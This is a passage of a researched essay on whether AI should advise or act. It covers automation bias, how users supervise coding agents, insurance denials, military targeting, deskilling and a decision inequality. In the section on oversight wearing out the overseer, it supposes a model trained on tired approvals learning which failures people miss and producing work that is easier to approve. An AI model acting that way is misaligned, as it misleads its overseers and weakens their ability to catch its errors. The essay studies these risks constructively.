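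Much of what looks like automation bias in that study was therefore ordinary error on hard cases. The remaining 17 points could be due to chance. Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, is listed among the authors' affiliations. Seeing the assistant's suggestions also made doctors more likely to include the right diagnosis in their top three.

The format of the advice may matter as much as its content. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. When the model's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list of five possibilities gave that diagnosis 63 to 80 percent of the time. Those who saw a single answer did so 25 to 31 percent of the time, and those who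 saw step-by-step reasoning did so 30 percent of the time.

This is surprising, because a list of alternatives should encourage a doctor to think. But the model made different mistakes in each format. Judging by its accuracy rates, it got seven of 20 cases wrong with the list, five with the single answer and four with the reasoning, so the seven may have been harder to get right.

Cited sources can also create false confidence. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology doctors could see the sources behind each AI answer and rated whether they supported it. When the AI was wrong and no source seemed to support it, doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign the sources at random, and doctors already leaning towards the AI's answer may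 have been more likely to think the sources supported it.

Other studies are more reassuring. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial with pathologists. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the researchers' strict definition of harm from adopting its mistake. Those 12 are 0.2 percent of all readings but 10 percent of the readings where the AI was wrong. Only the 10 percent figure measures how well people resist the AI's errors, because the 0.2 percent figure would be low for any AI that is seldom wrong.

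*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which some real patients talked to a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of specialists whose patients had used the chatbot from the notes of specialists whose patients had not, so the specialists evidently weren't copying its assessments wholesale. The comparison doesn't show what they would have done with a seriously wrong assessment.

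### How people supervise coding agents

Most of these experiments involved a short series of cases, while approval fatigue can build up over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) has data on longer use, from millions of interactions in late 2025 and early 2026. Many involved Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each action, but they can turn on automatic approval.

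People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The longest turns also grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds. The rise didn't jump when new models came out, so better models alone probably don't explain it. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

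Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, meaning that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise. It compares the turn lengths with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. It acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable, because METR measured the difficulty of tasks in idealised conditions, not how long the model ran. An overhang of this kind also doesn't show that users are too cautious, since people have good reason to keep checking a model that fails at half of its five-hour tasks.

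Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing how they oversee agents, not giving up oversight. New users review each action beforehand and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company therefore advises governments against requiring human approval of every action, a rule it expects would cause friction without necessarily making agents safer.

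The data fit this interpretation, but they also fit users paying less attention. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt it. Interruptions could therefore rise even if people stopped the agent less often overall. Part of the change may also come from users dropping out, since those who reach 750 sessions liked the agent enough to keep using it.

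The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users left more than 90 percent of turns uninterrupted. In about 32 percent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, and another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of the rest had little to do with oversight, such as those where users already had enough help to continue alone.

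Anthropic also examined its API, which other companies use to build on its models. People were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on the most complex, partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Overall, 73 percent of actions appeared to have a human in the loop and 0.8 percent appeared irreversible.

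These figures come from one company that sells the agent, and nearly half of the API activity was software engineering, where people can often test the result. Claude itself classified the actions, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand. On the API they could see only individual actions, so they could miss a later human review or mistake a simulated trade for a real one.

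### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, are much more pessimistic about the effect of experience. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using an agent has to do her own work while also checking the agent's plans, reasoning and actions, which it produces faster than she can read them. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. As she does less of the work herself, she may also lose the skill to recognise mistakes.

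Training could make the problem worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success, a tired user who accepts any fluent summary rewards the model for fluency. Later versions may then produce work that is easier to approve and harder to question. A model could also learn which failures people tend to miss.

Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because an agent's user has to follow a long plan as it unfolds and authorise actions along the way, rather than just judge the documents a search returns. They also doubt that people can adapt as fast as agents change. Their position paper reports no new experiment, and some of its evidence comes from activities such as essay writing, which differ a lot from supervising an agent. It makes a good case that the danger is real but can't show how large it is.

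Although the two sides reach different conclusions, neither wants people to approve every step. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reserving approval for consequential actions, grouping related changes into one review, and having people record their own view before they see the agent's. Making people stop and think seems to help. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students accepted 62.4 percent of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations when they used it freely, but 39.7 percent when the procedure included a reflection step.

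The main disagreement is whether users who have stopped approving each action still watch closely enough to catch a serious mistake. Someone could test this by planting errors in the agent's work and comparing how often new and experienced users notice them. Neither Anthropic nor Mitchell and colleagues report such a test.

### Signing insurance denials

Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) uses internal documents to describe how this worked at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. A system called PxDx picked out claims, and company doctors could reject them without opening the patient's file. The doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

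One doctor denied about 60,000 claims in a month. If she had spent 160 working hours on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each. One of the claims was for a $350 vitamin D test that a patient's doctor had ordered because of bone pain. The letter refusing to pay, which carried her signature, said that the test was not medically necessary.

Cigna describes PxDx as a simple, industry-standard process that speeds up payment for common, low-cost care, and says it is "not powered by AI or an algorithm", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*. The case is still relevant to AI because a more sophisticated system would not give the doctor more time to read the file.

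Patients have sued Cigna, and a federal judge let them pursue claims that it had breached its duties by not having a doctor evaluate medical necessity, as Courthouse News reported. He dismissed their claims for denial of benefits but let them try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The two sides were still questioning witnesses in August 2026, and the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) gives a trial date of November 2027. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

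Another lawsuit concerns nH Predict, an algorithm from a subsidiary of UnitedHealth that estimates how many days of rehabilitation a patient needs. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide and does not make coverage decisions. But Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, writes that internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the algorithm's projections, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. An employee could therefore disagree with the algorithm only by risking her job. Even if the target applied to an average, she might have had to shorten one patient's stay after extending another's.

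The plaintiffs allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed, and that those who did won about 90 percent of the time. The widely quoted "90 percent error rate" comes from the lawsuit and is the share of appealed denials that were reversed. The share of all denials that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The figures suggest that appeals are a poor substitute for a proper first review, since so few patients appeal.

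### Choosing military targets

Military commanders also use AI to propose targets and leave the decision to a person. Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in 2024 that Israeli intelligence officers had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants in Gaza. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, and others said the army knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 percent of cases. The officers were anonymous. The Israeli military disputed the account, saying its systems were only tools for analysts, who had to examine each target independently.

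In the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026, American forces used Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from Palantir. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. That average doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared targets months earlier.

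The strike and the children's deaths are established, but the cause is not. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

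Both companies' statements could be true even if human review failed. If an old record listed the school as a military building, software could have displayed that record unchanged, and an officer who checked the proposed target against the same record would have found a match. To catch the error, she would have needed separate evidence, such as a recent photograph, and enough time to look at it. Nobody has publicly established whether this happened at Minab, so we can't yet tell from this case whether AI made the mistake more likely.

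### When a human reviewer protects the system

Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that people usually can't do what the policies expect of them, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should not be using, because officials can answer any complaint about accuracy or fairness by saying that a person makes the final decision.

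A reviewer who catches a few errors is better than none if the government would have used the algorithm anyway. But if the government would have rejected the algorithm without the promise of human review, adopting it with weak review adds every error that the reviewer misses. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the agency's case.

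This arrangement also puts the reviewer at risk of taking the blame, in what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." The Cigna doctor's name was on the letter about the vitamin D test, although other people had built the system and set it up so that she did not have to open the file. If investigators ask only who approved a decision, they will identify the reviewer and may not look into anyone else's role.

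### Checking whether a reviewer still decides

The simplest way for an organisation to find out how much its reviewers are deciding is to look at how long they take. If a review takes less time than reading the file would, the reviewer can't have reviewed the file, and 1.2 seconds is clearly too short. Longer times are less conclusive, but careful reviewers should spend more time on complicated cases than on simple ones. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether reviewers have stopped doing this, and whether they no longer ask for more information when the stakes rise.

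A reviewer's rate of disagreement is much more useful alongside an independent estimate of how often the AI is wrong. Suppose specialists re-examine a random sample of cases and find errors in 5 percent of the AI's recommendations, but the reviewer disagrees with only 0.3 percent. Even if she is right every time she disagrees, she catches only 6 percent of the errors (0.3 ÷ 5). A high rate of disagreement proves less, because the recommendations she rejects may be correct.

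Planting errors in the AI's advice directly measures how often the person reviewing it catches them. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real luggage and recording whether the screener notices. A hospital could add unsafe prescription renewals to a doctor's queue, as long as it made sure that none reached a pharmacy. It should model them on mistakes the AI makes, because absurd ones would be too easy to spot. It would also need a fair number of them, because a doctor who catches 16 out of 20 could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

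The test should include correct recommendations too, or a doctor could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, included both kinds. Participants accepted 50 percent of the incorrect recommendations and rejected about 16 percent of the correct ones, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. More than half of the recommendations were wrong, which would be unusual for a working system, and people may be less alert when errors are rare.

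Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements are also a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work just to score well. For example, a reviewer who needs to show two minutes per case can leave the file open without reading it. Tests with planted errors are harder to game, but if managers use the results to punish people, reviewers will have a reason to reject anything doubtful. Mitchell and colleagues would instead treat a missed error as a sign that someone needs a break, a different task or more training.

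An organisation can also hide the AI's recommendation in a random share of cases, as Cusacovich and colleagues did. If reviewers differ from the AI in 15 percent of cases when they can't see its recommendation but in only 1 percent when they can, the recommendation changes about one decision in seven. Specialists could then examine a sample of the disputed cases to find out how many of those changes were improvements.

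## Does keeping AI advisory preserve human skill?

A doctor who checks an AI's prescription renewals can catch a dangerous one only if she knows enough to recognise it. An advisory limit therefore depends on human skill. It keeps her in practice only at the parts of the task she still does, though some people expect it to protect her skill because she still makes every decision. If the AI takes the history, checks for interactions and recommends "renew", she mostly practises reading recommendations.

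### How automation removes practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers automate an industrial plant because they consider the operator slow or unreliable, but then expect the same operator to watch the automation and take over if it fails. A skilled operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to correct herself. After years of watching a computer do it, the skilled operator may perform like the novice. She also usually has to take over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual handling.

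Knowledge fades in a similar way. People recall what they use often, and an operator learns how a plant behaves mainly by trying things and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never get that experience. She thought advice had the same drawback, because an operator who follows a computer's suggestions gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She also thought such an operator reacts more slowly than one who works out the steps herself.

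Bainbridge supported the argument with a few earlier studies, but it is difficult to test because people can do badly without a machine for different reasons. Their skill may have atrophied, they may never have learned it because they always had the machine's help, or they may still have it but make less effort because they are used to help. A single test without the machine can't distinguish these causes, which need different remedies. Practice should help with atrophy, people who never learned the skill need teaching, and lost effort might return soon after the machine is gone.

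### Falling detection at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence of skill loss from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and their average experience was nearly 28 years. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marked suspected growths on the live image, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those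 done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. They excluded each centre's first 100 examinations after the introduction, while the doctors were getting used to the system.

Before they started using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations, or 28.4 percent. Afterwards, on days when the AI was off, they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4 percent. This is a fall of six points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5. After adjustment for differences such as patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower.

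This AI only gave advice. It drew a mark on the screen, and the doctor decided whether to look closer and what to remove. If the AI caused the fall, an advisory limit does not by itself protect skill. The doctors were still practising removing growths, but the AI had taken over part of the search, and they got worse at searching.

The design does not rule out other explanations, however. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have hurried, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long doctors spent looking, and no recorded reason for more than a third of the examinations. In the review *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*,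 the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) adds that it is unclear whether chance alone determined which later patients were examined without AI. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, as one would expect if they had started with a few unusually good months.

Another reason for doubt is that doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is also below the 28.4 percent found before the AI arrived. Randomised trials have found that AI raises detection by about eight points. The doctors' skill may have declined so much that the AI couldn't make up for it. But the later patients may instead have had fewer adenomas, which would also have lowered the rate in examinations done without AI.

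Even if the AI caused the whole fall, atrophy is an unlikely explanation. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades, and the AI was off for nearly half of the later examinations, so the doctors were still practising without it. A change in effort or habit is more likely. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. They also cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less when using AI to detect growths. A habit of searching less widely could carry over to days when the AI was off.

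### Studies that found no loss

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at one Japanese centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half with AI and half without, after matching the two groups of patients on recorded characteristics. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates improved over time, and those who started with low rates showed no significant change. Okumura and colleagues concluded that unaided detection had not declined.

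The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

In a letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, Henry and East (2026) suggested a different problem, that AI might distract doctors by drawing their attention to tiny growths that rarely matter. Doctors had found more of the dangerous growths in the rooms without AI, including 31 invasive cancers compared with 16 in the rooms with it.

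Okumura and colleagues answered in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers were small and that the cancers averaged about two centimetres across, too large for AI to make much difference. They thought the two groups of patients more likely differed in some way the matching had missed. This is plausible, but it weakens their own study. If the matching missed a difference large enough to double the number of cancers, it could have missed others that affected the detection rates. Both sides agreed that nobody yet knows whether AI-assisted colonoscopy prevents more cancer.

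The exchange also exposes a weakness in the adenoma detection rate as a measure of this skill. The rate counts a patient with one tiny growth the same as a patient with a large one, so a doctor could keep up her rate while getting worse at finding the growths that matter most.

A Norwegian trial took the AI away altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the share of examinations that found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more:

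| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed significantly better or worse after it stopped using the AI than before it started. The less experienced doctors did better while they had the AI but did not clearly keep the gain.

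This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the Polish one. These doctors found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to become dependent. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the final period.

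Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the Polish study, suggest an explanation that fits both results. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI altogether. That would make it a change in effort or habit, though patients examined on AI-free days would still be worse off. Researchers could test the explanation by measuring the same doctors on AI-free days and again some weeks after removing the AI.

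### What airline pilots forget

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than doctors have worked with AI. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, about three-quarters of them in aircraft with a computer that handles navigation. The researchers switched off different parts of the automation to see which skills the pilots had kept.

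The 16 pilots' hand-flying skills had held up fairly well. With the autopilot off, and without the display that tells pilots which way to steer, they went off course on only one of 48 assigned legs while approaching the airport area. They missed their assigned altitude five times out of 48 and their assigned speed seven times. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots did much worse at navigating, which they had to do with radio beacons and a paper chart, without the computer or its map. Nearly all could still tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but many lost track of where they were or what came next. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

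Pilots also struggled to diagnose faulty instruments. When the researchers made an altimeter lag, all 16 noticed something wrong, but five never checked the other altimeters, which were working, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. In another test, the researchers blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, making every airspeed display wrong. Fifteen pilots followed the false reading until they triggered a warning that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings no longer produce enough lift. Half of the pilots triggered the warning at least four times, and one triggered it 13 times.

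These results match a 1971 study in which pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and work out their position. However, Casner and colleagues did not test their pilots before they began using automation and had no comparison group who had flown without it, so some of the pilots may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Pilots who said their minds wandered more during the simulation made more navigation errors, which suggests that following what the computer does may preserve some skill. But pilots who are less interested in navigation might both daydream more and navigate worse.

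A similar airspeed failure had already led to a real crash. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled. The sensors began working again within about a minute of the failure. The crew needed to lower the nose and keep it down, but they never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the ocean less than five minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

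Lack of training explains the accident at least as well as lost flying skill, the explanation people often give. French investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to handle unreliable airspeed there. The aircraft's design also contributed. When the measured speed became extremely low, the computer rejected the reading and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, the warning came back, which could have made the right action seem wrong. We can't tell from one accident how much each factor mattered, but this one shows how little time a crew may have to make up for missing practice.

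### Learning less and giving up sooner

The experienced doctors and pilots in these studies had learned their skills before automation took over part of the work. Beginners risk never learning those skills. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a basic coding task. All could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers prompted half to use an AI assistant too. In a quiz afterwards, engineers in the AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code.

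That weakness matters for advisory limits because someone who reviews an AI's code must be able to find its errors. But the trial was small and covered one task, so it can't show whether the engineers would have caught up with more experience. An engineer may also have no reason to learn a tool she will use only once.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone attempted three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and wrong answers cost them nothing. The table gives the results for those last three problems:

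| Experiment | Correct, after AI | Correct, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The gap in the top row is probably larger than the true effect. The researchers excluded people who solved too few of the early problems. Weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, while those without it were excluded. In the second fractions experiment, the researchers fixed this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap in correct answers shrank to six points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

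Atrophy can't explain these results, because people don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes. People without AI got more practice during the session, which probably helped them, and those who lost the AI may also have tried less hard. Liu and colleagues suggest that when an AI answers in seconds, working alone starts to feel slow and difficult. They tested people immediately after removing the AI, so the effect might fade within an hour or build up over months of daily use.

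Long reliance on automation can have more lasting effects. Scientific American also describes a 2018 study by information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they found that they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is the closest of these examples to true atrophy, since the accountants had spent years without doing the work themselves. A case study of one group can't show how common such losses are or how quickly people recover.

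*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that data on how people use AI can't answer the question for society as a whole, because such data mostly show people using skills they already have and don't show what beginners failed to learn. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but only in small groups. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

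### Ways to keep a skill in use

The most direct remedy is to work without the machine regularly. Bainbridge proposed that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) responded to the Polish study in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, recommending scheduled practice with the AI off, in routine work or in simulation. They also want hospitals to track doctors' performance with and without AI separately, so that a decline in unaided work is noticed even when the combined result is good.

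The colonoscopy studies give mixed evidence on whether regular practice without AI preserves skill. Doctors in both Poland and Japan did about half of their examinations without AI, and their unaided detection fell in Poland but not in Japan. If the Polish decline was real, working without AI half the time did not prevent it. Perhaps those doctors needed feedback on what they had missed, or a reason to search as carefully as before. No trial has compared doctors with and without scheduled AI-free practice.

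Practice must also include the part of the task that the machine normally does. Eleven of the pilots Casner and colleagues tested sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep up their skills. But they left on the display that showed them how to steer, so they practised the movements without the decisions. None practised navigating by radio beacon. A doctor who turns off an AI's automatic prescribing but still reads its recommendation does much the same thing.

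In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration issued a safety alert asking airlines to promote flying by hand when conditions are suitable. Airlines can easily follow this advice on quiet flights. But the pilots in the simulator had kept their hand-flying skills better than their ability to navigate and diagnose faults, so manual flying helps most if pilots also plan the route and track their own position. The alert was guidance, and no controlled study has compared airlines that followed it with airlines that did not.

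Simulators let people practise emergencies that are too dangerous or too rare to practise in normal work. Later in 2013, the same regulator adopted a rule requiring airline pilots to practise full stalls and unreliable airspeed by hand in simulators, with compliance required from March 2019. Bainbridge thought a very simple simulator could teach the basic behaviour of a plant, but that fast, accurate reactions required a realistic one. She also pointed out that people can't simulate faults they haven't thought of, so training should teach general ways of solving problems.

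Casner and colleagues found some support for her concern. Pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their regular training did no better in the simulated failures than pilots who had not, possibly because airlines keep rehearsing the same few failures. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it trained doctors on a fixed set of AI errors, because they would learn to recognise only those errors. Varying the errors, and sometimes including none, would make the training closer to real work.

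People could also form their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. This should give them practice at the whole decision, and comparing the two answers could teach them something. In the trial by Everett and colleagues described earlier, doctors who answered first scored only slightly lower than those who began with the AI's analysis, so answering first may reduce accuracy only a little. But that trial did not test whether doctors kept their skills, and none of the studies of skill loss tried this arrangement. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that techniques for making doctors stop and think might help, but have not tested any.

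The evidence for giving people hints instead of answers is somewhat better. In the second fractions experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65 percent of the problems without it. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had AI. The two groups had started with similar scores, but they chose how to use the AI, so the people who asked for hints may have been more motivated from the beginning. Liu and colleagues also cite a randomised study in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse when they later worked without it. The decline was smaller with a version designed as a tutor.

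The stricter advisory limit, under which the AI gives a doctor information but no recommendation, applies the same idea. She would still practise making the decision, but not searching for drug interactions. To avoid losing the AI's judgment altogether, an organisation could withhold the recommendation only in a sample of cases, or show it after she has decided.

Each of these remedies takes time, which may be scarcest for the people who need practice most. Bainbridge noted that the most reliable automation may require the most training, because its operators rarely have to step in. A company that buys an AI to save labour will be tempted to cut that training. Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

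### Skills that people can afford to lose

Losing a skill is not always a problem. Few people miss being able to extract square roots by hand, because calculators are cheap, reliable and easy to replace. Van de Sande and colleagues use the term "skill reallocation" for what happens when a dependable tool takes over part of a job and people turn their attention elsewhere. A doctor who spends less effort spotting growths might inspect more of the bowel wall or think harder about which growths matter. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or misleading.

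When people need a skill only as a backup, a rough calculation can show how much losing it matters. Suppose an AI raises a doctor's detection rate eight percentage points above its old level, but her unaided rate falls six points below it. Patients as a group still benefit if the AI is off for less than 57 percent of examinations (8 ÷ 14). If it is off for only 1 percent of them, the average gain is almost the full eight points.

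The trials behind the eight-point figure may exaggerate the benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that using AI may already have made doctors in the comparison groups worse at working alone. If so, the true gain over the level before AI might be only two points, and patients would be worse off overall once the AI was off for more than 25 percent of examinations (2 ÷ 8). Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before. Under either assumption, an occasional outage would do little harm on average, but a cyberattack that shut down the AI in every hospital on the same day could do a great deal.

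Some skills are also needed to learn others. Liu and colleagues argue that a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though a calculator can do the fractions. A junior programmer may need to write simple code for a few years before she can judge a complicated design. An experienced programmer loses less by no longer writing simple code. Organisations might therefore restrict AI more for trainees than for experts, although the Norwegian trial found that the less experienced doctors were the ones the AI helped.

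Not everyone has to keep every skill. A hospital may need only a few doctors who can work without its AI, if they practise often and other staff can wait for them to arrive. Relying on a few people works for a billing system that can stop for a day, but not for an aircraft in flight. If people can relearn a skill in an afternoon, keeping everyone in constant practice is probably a waste of time.

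If AI is limited to giving advice so that a person can catch its mistakes, however, she needs her skill for every recommendation, including when the AI appears to be working normally. A doctor who can no longer assess a renewal without help is a poor safeguard even if the AI never goes offline. If the limit exists so that people can make their own choices, they need different skills. A patient deciding whether to accept a risky operation needs to understand the risks and know what she values, but she doesn't need to be able to read the scan.

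## How can one decide whether an AI should advise or act?

Whether a doctor's review of an AI's recommendations does any good depends on how many errors she catches, how many correct recommendations she rejects, and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The inequality introduced earlier for prescription renewals combines these quantities. This is a simplified illustration rather than an established method, but working through it shows which facts matter most for a given task.

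### A rule for choosing

In that inequality, an AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer catches a share *c* of its errors but rejects a share *w* of its correct recommendations. A wrong action does harm *H*, a wrongful override does harm *D*, and each review costs *R* in labour and delay. Advice is better than action when the harm that review prevents exceeds the harm and expense that it adds:

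*e* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *e*) × *w* × *D* + *R*.

An AI might be wrong in 4 percent of cases, with a reviewer who catches half of its errors but rejects 5 percent of its correct recommendations. In 1,000 cases, the AI alone would make 40 mistakes. Review would prevent 20 of these but wrongly reject 48 of the 960 correct recommendations, raising the total to 68 mistakes. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the AI should act. Leaving aside the cost of the reviewer's time for now, review is worthwhile only if a wrong action is more than 2.4 times as harmful as a wrongful rejection (48 ÷ 20).

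This threshold moves when the reviewer or the AI changes:

| Situation | Errors caught per 1,000 cases | Correct recommendations rejected | Threshold (*H* ÷ *D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 20 | 48 | 2.4 |
| Reviewer loses skill and catches only 30% of errors | 12 | 48 | 4 |
| AI improves and is wrong in only 1% of cases | 5 | 49.5 | 9.9 |

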